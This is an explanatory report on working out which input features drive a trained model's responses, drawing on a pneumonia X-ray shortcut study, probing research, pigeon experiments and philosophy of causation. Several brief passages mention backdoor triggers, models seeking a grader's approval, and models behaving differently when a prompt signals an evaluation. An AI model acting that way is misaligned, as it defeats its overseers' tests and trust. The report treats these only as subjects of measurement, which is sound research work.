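# Identifying which input features drive a trained model's behaviour, and whether one description of them is right

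## What it means for a feature to drive a response

A trained model, such as an image classifier or a language model, computes outputs from inputs using millions or billions of numbers set during training. Nobody specifies which properties of the input the output should depend on. The training examples rule out some properties, but usually several others fit the examples equally well, and the model may depend on any of these or on a mixture. Knowing which ones it depends on is important in medicine, where a classifier will be used on patients unlike those in its training data, and in AI safety, where a model may behave well for reasons that later cease to hold. Psychologists have long studied a version of this problem in animals under the name "stimulus control", and philosophers ask a related question about what determines the content of a thought.

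### The pneumonia classifier

In a well-known radiology study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional neural networks, then the usual kind of image classifier, to detect pneumonia in frontal chest X-rays. Their dataset had 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

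A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Differences in how often images were labelled with pneumonia may explain the drop. The rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, against 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana, which Zech and colleagues attribute to sicker inpatients and more liberal labelling at Mount Sinai. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image scores 0.861 on the pooled test set. Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was right on 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in a corner of the picture to mark left and right, but other parts of the image were also enough to identify the hospital. In a sample of 100 NIH images,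 an average of 35.7 out of 49 regions each identified it with at least 95% certainty.

To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, the team built five data sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, with pneumonia at 5% overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two. With an even split, the classifier scored 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, it scored 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

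The hospital was probably one of several influences on the jointly trained network's output, and nobody measured its share. Within a single hospital, the hospital is a constant and cannot help to rank patients, yet the network still scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, so something else also drove its output. That could have been the department where the patient was X-rayed rather than anything in the lungs. At Mount Sinai, patients X-rayed on the wards had more pneumonia than those in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart every time. Later writers tend to overstate the result. For example, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a classifier that learned to recognise the hospital instead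 of the disease.

The general problem persists in later networks. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that every architecture it compared performed well on familiar data but consistently poorly on outside data.

### The terms

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for a part of the model, such as a neuron, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment. Philosophers call the internal part the vehicle of a representation and the thing it stands for the content. Researchers also don't agree on which internal part to call a feature. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), it may be a direction in the network's activations or a node in a circuit, which is a subnetwork that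 accounts for some behaviour.

"Feature" can mean two things, so this report uses two longer names. An *input feature* is a property that an input has or lacks, such as containing a given word, showing a red object or coming from Mount Sinai. An *internal feature* is a pattern of activity inside the network that researchers take to stand for something. It is often a direction in activation space, the space whose coordinates are the activity levels of a layer's units. Whether the pattern does stand for anything is a separate question. *Use and usability* (2026), a comparison of concepts of representation across several fields, uses the neutral term "internal state" for whatever one measures before answering it.

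A *response* is the output to be explained, such as a label, a probability, the next word or an action. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an input or an internal state, made to see its effect. An input feature *drives* a response if changing that feature, with the other features held fixed, changes the response or its probability.

A *trigger* is an input feature whose presence switches a model into a distinct behaviour, as when a code word makes an otherwise helpful assistant refuse every request. A trigger and its behaviour are together called a *backdoor* if someone deliberately trained them into the model. The hospital in the pneumonia study would not be a trigger, because at most it moved a score up or down.

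*Reward* is the number that training uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour, and the *grader* is the process, human or automatic, that scores the model's outputs. The model's computation need not involve either. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can consistently take actions that earn high reward without representing reward internally.

### Present, decodable, used

"The network picked up the hospital" can mean three things. It can mean that the hospital is present in the input, so that some procedure could work it out from the pixels. It can mean that the hospital is decodable from the network, so that somebody who saw only the network's internal activity could work it out. Or it can mean that the hospital affects the output. People often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

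The network that named the hospital with over 99.9% accuracy shows that the information was in the images. Because it was a different network from the pneumonia classifier, it doesn't show what the classifier did. Testing decodability requires a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the internal activity of the model under study. Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, applied such probes to models that link X-rays with text, and could still recover the source of the images. They took their source labels from the way the data set was organised, not from verified hospital names, so "source" is less precisely defined there than in the 2018 study.

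Whether a probe finds a feature depends on the kind of probe. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example in which a network stores two independent features, f₁ and f₂, in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The best linear decoder explains half the variance of each feature, whatever the value of p. A nonlinear decoder can treat f₁ as 1 when h is positive and f₂ as 1 when h is negative. It is wrong only when both features are 1, so it explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance of each, or about 0.99 when p is 0.01. Poor performance by a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

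A probe's success does not prove that the network uses what the probe detects. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) count a characteristic as one of a network's features only if the network extracts it and it influences later computation. They construct an example that meets the first condition but not the second. One layer neatly separates two groups of inputs, but a later layer, with all its weights at zero, sends both to the same output. A probe at the earlier layer would score perfectly on a distinction that has no effect on the output. If changing a characteristic of the input changes the output, it is safer to infer that the network extracts that characteristic, because in a deterministic network a change of input cannot alter the output without altering the activity in between.

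Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, considered it unclear how to establish whether a model uses a patient characteristic that it encodes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, have since measured how far encoding and use differ in six models, using 230,697 X-rays. From each model's embedding (the list of numbers in its final layer), they subtracted whatever a linear formula could predict from a given patient attribute. They then retrained a classifier for findings such as pneumonia on the remainder and measured how far its AUC fell. Probes decoded the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.942, but removing sex lowered the classifier's AUC by less than 0.001. Probes decoded heart failure less well, at 0.774, yet removing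 it lowered the classifier's AUC by 0.018, the largest drop among 24 attributes. The strength of the association between attribute and finding in the patient records accounted for about half the variation in these drops. This is consistent with the engineered data sets of 2018, in which the classifier relied more on the hospital as the hospital became more predictive.

Kim and colleagues call their measure associational, and two limits of their method support that description. They retrained the classifier after each removal, so a small drop in performance might mean that the new classifier found a substitute for something the old one had used. The subtraction also removed only the linear part, so a nonlinear probe could still predict the patient's sex from what was left, with an AUC of 0.97. However, when they repeated the removal with a nonlinear method for five attributes, the order was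 the same.

Shi and colleagues grade such claims on six levels. The lowest two concern whether the feature can be decoded. The third requires recovering the direction along which the feature lies, and the fourth requires replacing the network's activity with a reconstruction without disturbing its behaviour. The fifth requires that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and the sixth requires that the account correctly predicts cases it was not fitted to. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the others.

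By this standard, the evidence that the classifier relied on the hospital is good but indirect. The experiment with five engineered data sets varied the training data, and it showed that a classifier trained on unbalanced data performs poorly at other hospitals. A direct test of the finished classifier would involve changing the marks that identify the hospital on an X-ray, leaving the lungs unaltered, and checking whether the score changed. Zech and colleagues report no such test, which would have been hard to carry out because covering the metal token leaves dozens of other regions that also identify the hospital.

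### Four rules for a thousand objects

An X-ray has too many properties to list, so a simpler example helps. Suppose a model is trained on 500 red round objects labelled "yes" and 500 blue square objects labelled "no", and it classifies all 1,000 correctly. If only colour and shape matter, four rules fit the data perfectly.

| Rule for answering "yes" | Red round (seen) | Blue square (seen) | Red square (unseen) | Blue round (unseen) |
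|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | yes | no | yes | no |
| Round | yes | no | no | yes |
| Red and round | yes | no | no | no |
| Red or round | yes | no | yes | yes |

Neither another 500 red round objects nor a held-out test set of the same two kinds, however large, would help to choose between the four rules. Testing a classifier only on new images from the hospitals that supplied its training images has the same weakness. The two unseen combinations, a red square and a blue round object, do separate the rules, because each rule gives a different pair of answers to them. Both tests are necessary. If the model answers "yes" to a red square, it may be following "red" or "red or round", and only its answer to a blue round object can show which.

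Whether a feature drives a response can also depend on the values of the other features, which the phrase "with the rest held fixed" does not specify. Under the rule "red or round", painting a red round object blue does not change the answer, because the object is still round. A tester who tried only that would conclude that colour has no effect, but painting a blue square red does change the answer.

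If the objects also differed in size, with all the red round ones large and all the blue square ones small, there would be eight combinations of features, of which training showed two. A rule could give either response to each of the other six, so 2⁶ = 64 rules would fit the data. In general, if n two-valued features were perfectly correlated in training, 2ⁿ − 2 combinations are unseen and 2 to the power of (2ⁿ − 2) rules fit the data. For five features, that is more than a billion rules.

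Instead of testing a billion rules, experimenters narrow them down with an assumption, for example that the model's response depends on a single feature. If the candidates are colour, shape and size, two test objects are enough to tell them apart, a small red square and a small blue round object. "Yes" to the red square means colour, "yes" to the blue round object means shape, and "no" to both means size. The rule is then *identifiable*, meaning that a stated kind of evidence fixes it uniquely under stated assumptions. But suppose the model answers "yes" when an object has at least two of the three features red, round and large. This rule fits all the training data and gives "no" for both test objects, so the tester wrongly reports that the model responds to size alone. Testing a large blue square would have revealed the mistake, because the model would have answered "no" where a size rule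 gives "yes".

### Why more than one description may survive

In the example, the choice of rule is *underdetermined* because the model has had too few tests. The evidence so far does not settle the choice, but showing the model a red square and a blue round object could.

When several descriptions of different breadth are all true, more tests will not help to choose between them. A model that answers "yes" to every red thing also answers "yes" to every red round thing, so no experiment will refute either statement. The choice depends on how broad a description should be.

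Two descriptions can differ in meaning but be true of exactly the same inputs, as "has three sides" and "has three angles" are for figures drawn with straight lines. Such descriptions are *coextensive*. A model's behaviour cannot show which of them is right, though something inside the model still might. If no fact favoured either one, the question of which is right would be *indeterminate*, but whether that ever happens is disputed.

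Two descriptions of a model can differ only in their level of detail, or they can make conflicting predictions, and it matters which. Williams and colleagues suspect that interpretability researchers sometimes mistake the first case for the second. When one setting of a method finds a single internal feature and another setting splits it into several, researchers tend to conclude that the method has failed to find the network's true parts. Biologists, by contrast, describe the same organism at the level of organs, cells and molecules without assuming that only one level is right. The comparison is fair for split features, but it does not extend to rules such as "red" and "round", which make different predictions about a red square, so at most one of them can be right.

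### What a finished answer contains

A complete answer describes the feature, the range of inputs the description covers, and its error rate over that range. If a model in fact follows "red and round" but is described as answering "yes" to red things, the description is never wrong on inputs like the training data. It is wrong a quarter of the time on an equal mix of the four combinations of colour and shape, because it fails on every red square. If the model followed "round" instead, the same description would be wrong half the time on that mix. An error rate means very little without a stated range of inputs. For the same reason, Højmark and colleagues treat the pursuit of a grader's approval as something a model does on a specified distribution of inputs, not as a trait it has or lacks everywhere.

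Nobody has given an answer of this form for the pneumonia classifier. The published AUCs cannot provide one, because they measure how well the classifier agrees with the diagnoses in the hospital records, while a description's error rate measures how often the description disagrees with the classifier, including on images the classifier gets wrong.

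## Saying what the stimulus is and how broadly to describe it

The first step in finding what drives a response is to write down a candidate before testing it. Anyone who looks for a cause after seeing the response can nearly always find some property of the input that seems to fit. Psychologists ran into this problem in the 1950s, when they extended the idea of stimulus control from laboratory animals to human speech.

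### Chomsky's objection to Skinner

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner studied how events around an animal control what it does. In his standard experiment, a rat presses a bar and receives a food pellet. If pellets come only while a light is flashing, the rat learns to press only then, and the light now controls the pressing. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner proposed that properties of a speaker's surroundings control what the speaker says in much the same way.

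The linguist Noam Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, replied that neither a broad nor a narrow definition of "stimulus" gave Skinner what he needed. On the broad definition, any physical event that reaches the organism is a stimulus and anything the organism does is a response. Chomsky argued that nobody had shown that behaviour defined this way follows laws, because so much depends on attention, intention and whim. On the narrow definition, an event is a stimulus only if some behaviour depends on it in a regular, reproducible way. Behaviour then follows laws by definition, but most of what an animal does no longer counts as behaviour. Skinner had adopted the narrow definition in an earlier book. Chomsky complained that Skinner did not keep to it, and used laboratory results to show that his system was scientific and loose analogies to show that it covered speech.

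Skinner gave the example of a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch", and he attributed the remark to very subtle properties of the painting. Chomsky objected that if the person had instead said that the painting was hanging too low or clashed with the wallpaper, or had brought up last summer's camping trip, Skinner could only say that some other property of the painting controlled the response. Similarly, if someone looks at a red chair and says "red", the stimulus is redness, and if they say "chair", it is chairness. A suitable property is always available, because there are as many properties as there are descriptive expressions with different meanings. Chomsky wrote that "we identify the stimulus when we hear the response", so an account of this kind cannot predict what anyone will say.

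If a language model refuses a request, a reader may decide that the wording was subtly hostile, though the same reader might have found it subtly polite if the model had complied.

It is easy to find a property that fits a model's answers after seeing them. Suppose a tester describes inputs using 20 yes-or-no properties, and each candidate explanation is the presence or absence of one property, or a combination of two such conditions on different properties. That makes 40 single conditions and 760 pairs, or 800 candidates. If the model's answers to ten inputs are coin tosses, a candidate chosen beforehand has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. But on average about 0.8 of the 800 candidates will match, so a tester who chooses afterwards will often find a perfect match even though the answers are random.

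Chomsky also complained that some of Skinner's stimuli were not present. Skinner held that a specific person or thing controls the use of a proper noun, but Chomsky had often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" when neither the man nor the city was there to stimulate him. Input features, as defined earlier, avoid this problem because they are properties of the input the model receives. A model may output "Moscow" because of something in its training, but that is a claim about the model's history and needs different evidence.

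### A candidate named in advance

The best-known reply came from the psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale, in *On Chomsky's Review of Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1970). MacCorquodale agreed that Skinner's account of speech was an untested hypothesis, but did not think this was a reason to reject it. He also stressed that the painting is only one of several variables acting on a speaker at once. The others help explain which of the possible remarks the speaker makes. If a friend has just asked where the painter came from, "Dutch" becomes much more likely than "hanging too low", and an observer can hear the question before the answer.

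The reply shows that Skinner's claim could be tested, but it does not test it. Testing it would require saying which paintings ought to produce "Dutch" before hearing what people say about them. This is possible even for subtle properties. The review *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* describes experiments in which pigeons were trained to sort paintings as cubist or impressionist. Art historians had classified the paintings before the experiments began. If a pigeon also sorts new paintings correctly, then something that goes with the school controls its pecking, though this might be the sharpness of the edges or the range of colours.

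George Reynolds's 1961 paper, *Attention in the pigeon*, came closer to isolating the property. Reynolds rewarded two pigeons for pecking a key when it showed a white triangle on a red background, but not when it showed a white circle on a green one. Once the birds had learned the difference, he presented red, green, the triangle and the circle separately. One bird pecked mostly at red and rarely at the triangle, and the other did the reverse.

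The two birds had the same training and reached the same performance, so no one could have told from their training records that colour controlled one bird's responses and shape the other's. Testing colour and shape separately could reveal this because the rules that fit the training, like the four rules for red round objects, predict different responses to each element alone. Reynolds counted an animal as attending to one aspect of its surroundings if varying or removing that aspect, independently of the others, changed what the animal did. This is nearly the definition of "drive" used here.

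Chomsky's objection does not apply to an experiment like this. Reynolds chose the four elements before the test, he could tell that a key was red without watching the bird, and either bird could have proved him wrong by pecking at the circle. Chomsky himself accepted that bar-pressing in rats is lawful under adequate controls, and wrote that one cannot control the property to which a person responds "except in highly artificial cases". Testing a trained model is such a case. The tester can write any input, present it thousands of times and restart the model from the same state each time, which is more control than Reynolds had over his pigeons.

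With only two birds, the experiment could show that individuals differ but not how often. Wilkie and Masson's (1976) re-evaluation, also titled *Attention in the pigeon*, used the same pairs of shape and colour and again tested the elements without reward. It then added a test of "resistance to reinforcement", which measures how the birds respond when pecking at the elements begins to earn food. A second test is useful because a bird may have learned something about the triangle that it does not show by pecking in the first. A failure to peck shows only that the element, presented alone, did not produce that response.

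Which element gains control can also depend on how the experimenter makes the display. A replication with human participants, *La atención en humanos según Reynolds (2015)*, found that the controlling part of the compound changed when the experimenters altered one of its physical properties. Control can also be shared between elements. *Focused and distributed* (Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman, 2026) describes attention in pigeons learning categories as ranging from concentrated on one feature to spread over several. A tester who lists the candidates as "colour or shape" therefore assumes that a single feature has control, which may be false.

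### Red or scarlet

A tester who knows that colour matters still has to decide how broadly to describe it. The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced the standard example in 1992. A pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at things of any shade of red, and at nothing else. She pecks at a scarlet tile. Did she peck because the tile was red or because it was scarlet?

Most people prefer "red" as the description of what made Sophie peck. "Scarlet" seems too narrow, because she would also have pecked at crimson, and "coloured" seems too broad, because she would not have pecked at green. Yablo called a cause *proportional* if it is neither too specific nor too general for its effect. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* sets out his definition, which uses screening off. One property screens off a more specific one if the effect would still have occurred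 with the first present and the second absent. Red screens off scarlet, because Sophie would still have pecked at a red tile that was not scarlet. A property is *enough* for the effect if it screens off all its more specific versions, and *required* if no more general version screens it off. Red passes both tests. Scarlet fails the second because red screens it off. Coloured fails the first because Sophie would not have pecked at a tile that was coloured but not red.

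Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with saying "scarlet". On the strictest view, a claim about causes is true only if the cause is proportional, so it is false that the tile's being scarlet made Sophie peck. Ezra Rubenstein's survey, *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, finds that writers often discuss this view but rarely endorse it, and names Christian List, Peter Menzies and Michael Strevens as exceptions. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* attributes the view to Yablo, but Rubenstein calls that a mistake and quotes Yablo's remark that the more proportional of two candidates is "normally" to be preferred.

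Both sides may be partly right. According to *Causation and determinable properties* (Crane, 2007), Yablo also requires that the effect would not have happened without the cause. Crane applies this test to a bull enraged by a matador's scarlet cape. If the cape had not been scarlet, it would most likely have been a slightly different red, and the bull would still have charged. By this test, scarlet is not the cause in Sophie's case either, even if proportionality in general is only a preference.

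Crane also presents an argument for the opposite conclusion, based on the idea that only completely specific properties, such as an exact mass or an exact shade, give things their causal powers. If so, "red" is not strictly a cause at all, and neither is "scarlet" if it covers more than one shade. The equivalent claim for an image classifier is that only the exact pixel values caused the output. That is hard to deny for a single output, but it doesn't help predict the output for the next image.

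The philosopher James Woodward takes a more permissive view. On his interventionist account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Replacing the scarlet tile with a green one would stop Sophie pecking, so the scarlet colour was a cause. In a blog post, *Proportionality*, Woodward writes that a causal claim can assert a dependence that does not exist (falsity), as when someone says that Sophie pecks at any coloured target, or leave out one that does (omission). Omission comes in degrees, so proportionality is a merit that a claim can have more or less of. The claim that scarlet caused the pecking is true, but it is less informative than the claim that red did, because it leaves out the other shades of red.

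Others think the problem with "scarlet" is what it implies in conversation. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* reports Thomas Bontly's suggestion that a speaker who mentions a detail implies that it mattered, so "scarlet" can be true and still mislead. Cei Maslen objected that the more specific claim is not really more informative. Although "scarlet" gives more information about the tile, "red" gives more about what Sophie would do with other tiles, which is the kind of information that matters when testing a model.

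Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober argued against proportionality altogether. Suppose that a quantity Y depends on a quantity X, and that Y equals 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. If X is 3, it seems true that this caused Y to be 6. Under a strict proportionality rule, however, that claim would be false, because Y would also have been 6 if X had been 22. Woodward accepts this objection to the strict rule, but it doesn't apply to his own version, because "X is 3" merely omits the other value.

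Shapiro and Sober explain the preference for "red" by appeal to contrasts, a view Rubenstein (2023) sets out in detail in *Cohesive proportionality*. On this view, the tile's being scarlet rather than crimson made no difference to whether Sophie pecked, but its being scarlet rather than cyan did. The claim that scarlet caused the pecking therefore has no fixed truth value until someone specifies the alternative. People reject the claim, they say, because they usually compare scarlet with another red.

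Rubenstein replies that some alternatives deserve more weight than others. One can almost always find a distant alternative that changes the response, so finding one proves little. Testing neighbouring colours shows where the response stops. Similarly, replacing a language model's whole prompt with random letters will usually change the answer, whatever feature of the prompt was responsible for the original one.

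### Grouping inputs by their effects

Machine-learning researchers have arrived at much the same idea as proportionality by another route. Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues wanted to find the right large-scale description of an image, such as "red traffic light", starting from pixels. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* explains their method, called causal feature learning. For each possible input x, let p(Y | do(x)) be the probability of each response Y when an experimenter sets the input to x. Two inputs belong to the same group if these probabilities are the same:

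x₁ ~ x₂ if and only if p(Y = y | do(x₁)) = p(Y = y | do(x₂)) for every response y.

If the inputs are hues, numbered from 0 to 360 degrees, and Sophie always pecks at red hues and never at others, the method produces two groups, red and not red. The instruction "show her something red" then has a definite effect, because she responds the same way whichever red hue is chosen. Adding any other hue to the red group would mix hues with different effects.

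The method is hard to apply to real data because probabilities are rarely exactly equal. Suppose Sophie pecks at scarlet 98% of the time and at crimson 97% of the time. Strictly, these are separate groups, but a tester would need to show her each shade about 3,800 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Most testers would treat the two as one group, which means choosing a tolerance. But then the probabilities alone no longer determine the groups. Hue 10 may be close enough to hue 11, and 11 to 12, while 10 and 40 are far apart, so somebody has to decide where to divide the hues.

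The paper also answers a challenge from Laura Franklin-Hall. Suppose a tester considers only two hues, scarlet and cyan. Changing cyan to scarlet starts Sophie's pecking and changing scarlet to cyan stops it, so a variable with just these two values seems to match the response as well as "red or not red" does. The paper prefers the broader variable because the claim about red implies the claim about scarlet and cyan, but not vice versa. However, a tester who has shown Sophie only scarlet and cyan would need to try crimson, orange and green before making the broader claim.

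### Causes joined by "or"

A rule that a cause should be as general as possible while still being sufficient for its effect can lead us to choose a cause that is too broad. Franklin-Hall imagines that Sophie also pecks if someone tickles her chin. "The tile was red or someone tickled her chin" is then more general than "the tile was red", and is also sufficient for pecking. One can add food, or an electric current to the cerebellum, and continue until the list contains everything that would make her peck. By this rule, the cause of the peck is the whole list, not the redness of the tile.

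Woodward's approach offers a possible solution, which Thomas Blanchard has developed. A good explanation should identify what to change to get a different result. "Red or tickled" does this poorly. Nobody is tickling Sophie, so the way to stop her pecking is to change the tile, and the mention of tickling is irrelevant. Blanchard would reject a cause as too general if it is equivalent to a list on which only one item made a difference.

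Rubenstein shows that Blanchard's rule also rejects "red". Any red tile is either red while it is raining in Cambridge or red while it is not raining hard in Cambridge. If it is raining hard there, only the first description is true, and changing that by removing the red tile would stop the pecking. The second description is false and makes no difference. By Blanchard's rule, "red" is therefore too general, and a proper explanation of the peck must mention the weather in Cambridge. The example is absurd, but the rule does not exclude it. Interventions show which of the listed variables matter, but somebody has to draw up a sensible list first.

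Rubenstein's own repair restricts causes to *cohesive* ones. Colours form a space, with dimensions for hue, saturation and brightness, in which similar colours lie close together. Scarlet is a connected region of this space, and so is red, which contains it, so both are cohesive. "Red or green" is not cohesive, because it consists of two separate regions. "Red or tickled" is not a region in any such space, because colours and tickles do not share a scale of similarity. A cause should be as general as possible while remaining sufficient and cohesive, which for Sophie is red. On the strict form of this rule, scarlet is not a cause, because one can extend it smoothly to red. Rubenstein allows that a less strict form may be right, and then scarlet may also count as a cause.

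You can't tell from a description's grammar whether it covers a single connected region. "Red or orange" contains an "or" but covers one connected region, while a made-up word such as "gred", for things that are red or green, covers two separate ones. In a space of separate points, such as a five-point political scale, "far left or centre left" is cohesive because the two are neighbours, but "far left or centre" is not, because it skips the point between them.

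Rubenstein does not expect there to be one correct measure of cohesion, or the repair to give a definite verdict in every case. The repair also leaves some examples unresolved. His companion survey, *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, discusses the claim that Socrates died because he drank hemlock. "He drank some poison" is more general and sounds no more like a list, but "he drank hemlock" seems at least as good an explanation.

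A more serious difficulty for testing a model is that cohesion concerns the cause of one response. Suppose Sophie had learned to peck at both red and green. When she pecks at a scarlet tile, "because it was red" is a good explanation of that peck. But as a general description of what makes her peck, "red" would be wrong about every green tile. Similarly, if a model follows the rule "red or round", a tester should not reject that rule because it looks like a list. Cohesion is better used to decide how to report the result. "Red or green" should be reported as two entries, each with its own tests, because evidence about shades of red does not show where the green region ends.

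Whose similarity space one uses also matters. In a variation on the example, Rubenstein supposes that physicists discover a simple property that red and green surfaces share. He thinks this would not make "red or green" a better cause of the pecking, because Sophie's visual system responds to colour, not to that property. By the same reasoning, the similarity space for a neural network should match how the network processes its inputs. Inputs that look unrelated to a person may be close together in that space, and a list of inputs that seems arbitrary may form a single region.

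### Contrast, range and vocabulary

These disputes leave a tester with three choices to record before the test, because each can change whether a description comes out right.

A claim that a feature explains a response needs to specify which other response would have occurred without that feature. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", the painting probably explains why they didn't say "Italian", while what someone has just asked them probably explains why they didn't say "hanging too low". Similarly, the features that make a language model refuse rather than comply may differ from those that make it refuse curtly rather than at length. The input needs a contrast as well. Replacing "scarlet" with "crimson" in a prompt tests something different from deleting the word, and may give a different result.

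The range of inputs affects how broad a description needs to be. In Shapiro and Sober's example, only 3 and 22 give the result 6. "X is 3" perfectly describes when the result is 6 if the inputs run from 0 to 10, but it misses 22 if they run from 0 to 30.

Explaining an output by a feature the input lacks requires choosing a range of alternative inputs to consider. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* discusses a well-known puzzle about a plant that dies because nobody waters it. The plant would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered it, but most people blame the gardener. Several of the theories can agree with that judgment, but only if they treat watering by the gardener as a relevant possibility and watering by the Queen as an irrelevant one. An input to a language model lacks almost every sentence that anyone could write, and adding some of them would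 change the output. "The model answered because the prompt did not contain a warning" is informative only if prompts with warnings are among the inputs under study.

The vocabulary is the set of terms that a description may use. Without a limit on these terms, the tester can always find some property to fit the response, which is Chomsky's problem again. Allowing broad terms such as "red" as well as exact values is reasonable, but not every theory requires it. According to the survey, Woodward once faulted descriptions that distinguished causes with the same effect, but he later dropped this objection. His later version permits broad terms without requiring them, so a complete list of hues with Sophie's response to each would do as well as "red". He answers the suggestion that fundamental physics would then always give the best explanation by pointing out that nobody ever has the full physical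 details.

That reply is weaker for a neural network, because its developers have every weight and pixel value, and this full numerical description reproduces the output exactly. But a person cannot work out from the numbers which changes to the input would leave the output the same. Readers need to know this, so there is still a reason to use broader terms.

Terms also need definitions that somebody can apply without seeing the response. For Sophie, a usable entry would give the range as single tiles shown under white light to a hungry bird that nobody is touching. It would say that she pecks within five seconds if the tile's hue lies between two limits, given in degrees. If the entry says only "red" and Sophie ignores an orange-red tile, the tester can decide afterwards that the tile was not really red.

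## Testing a candidate feature by changing the input

The direct way to test a candidate feature is to change it in the input, leave everything else alone and see whether the model's response changes. Few edits change only that feature, and most arguments about the results are about what else the edit changed. Testers use four main designs to answer slightly different questions.

### Four designs

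A *matched pair* is two inputs that differ in only one feature. This method works well when there is a single candidate feature that can be edited without changing the rest of the input. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes such a test of whether language models behave differently when a prompt is presented as an evaluation. The surrounding text is the same in every prompt except for one clause, which describes the request as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a user in a live interaction, or as a standalone request. The same speaker makes the request each time, because a model may give more weight to a system instruction than to a user. Each task has two paraphrases so that the result does not depend on one wording. In the pilot study, another language model checked that the paraphrases asked for the same thing, in place of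 the three human annotators that the full protocol requires.

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the tester has to sample both prompts in the pair repeatedly and compare rates. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) took ten answers with a cue in the prompt and ten without it. A cue counted as having an effect if it raised the rate of the answer it pointed to by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the rate changed by at most 15 points. The study excluded everything in between. With only ten samples per prompt, if a cue really raised the rate from 50% to 80%, about one question in five would still end up in the "no effect" group.

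*Full crossing* tests every combination of several features. It is the right design when the effect of one feature may depend on another, as it does under the rule "red or round". Suppose there are two features, each present (1) or absent (0), and let y₁₀ be the response rate when only the first is present. The first feature's effect is y₁₁ − y₀₁ when the second is present and y₁₀ − y₀₀ when it is absent. The difference between these two effects,

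(y₁₁ − y₀₁) − (y₁₀ − y₀₀),

is called the *interaction*. A matched pair measures only one of the two effects, so it cannot reveal an interaction.

The number of versions needed for crossing grows quickly, since n two-valued features require 2ⁿ versions of each input. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) crossed three properties of a marking prompt, each with three settings, which makes 27 prompts. Three language models marked 146 assignments under all 27, giving 11,826 marks. The settings for one property were no guidance about the spread of marks, the usual frequency of each grade, and those frequencies plus a warning that language models bunch their marks in the middle. No prompt contained the warning without the frequencies, so the experiment cannot show what effect the warning would have alone.

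In a *cue conflict*, two features point to different answers, and the tester records which one the response follows. Reynolds could have tested his pigeons this way by showing them the rewarded triangle on the unrewarded green background. The design suits features that normally occur together and that each point to a definite answer.

*Suppression* means removing or weakening one feature and measuring how much performance falls. It is useful for testing how much ordinary performance depends on that feature, and it doesn't require an opposing feature.

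### A cat with elephant skin

Researchers have used both cue conflict and suppression to test whether image classifiers recognise objects by their shape or by their surface texture, and have reached opposite conclusions. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested four convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. At the time, many researchers believed that such networks assemble edges into parts and parts into whole objects.

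Geirhos and colleagues first removed cues from images. The networks recognised greyscale photographs about as well as people did, but were much worse than people on black silhouettes and outlines. This may have been because they needed texture, or because they had never seen silhouettes or outlines in training, since networks often do badly on unfamiliar kinds of image.

The cue-conflict images were meant to avoid this problem by looking more like photographs. The team used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another, to combine 160 pictures of objects with 48 textures from the same 16 categories. They produced 1,280 images, using only source pictures that all four networks had classified correctly. One image showed a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and its next two guesses were a lemur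 and a black swan.

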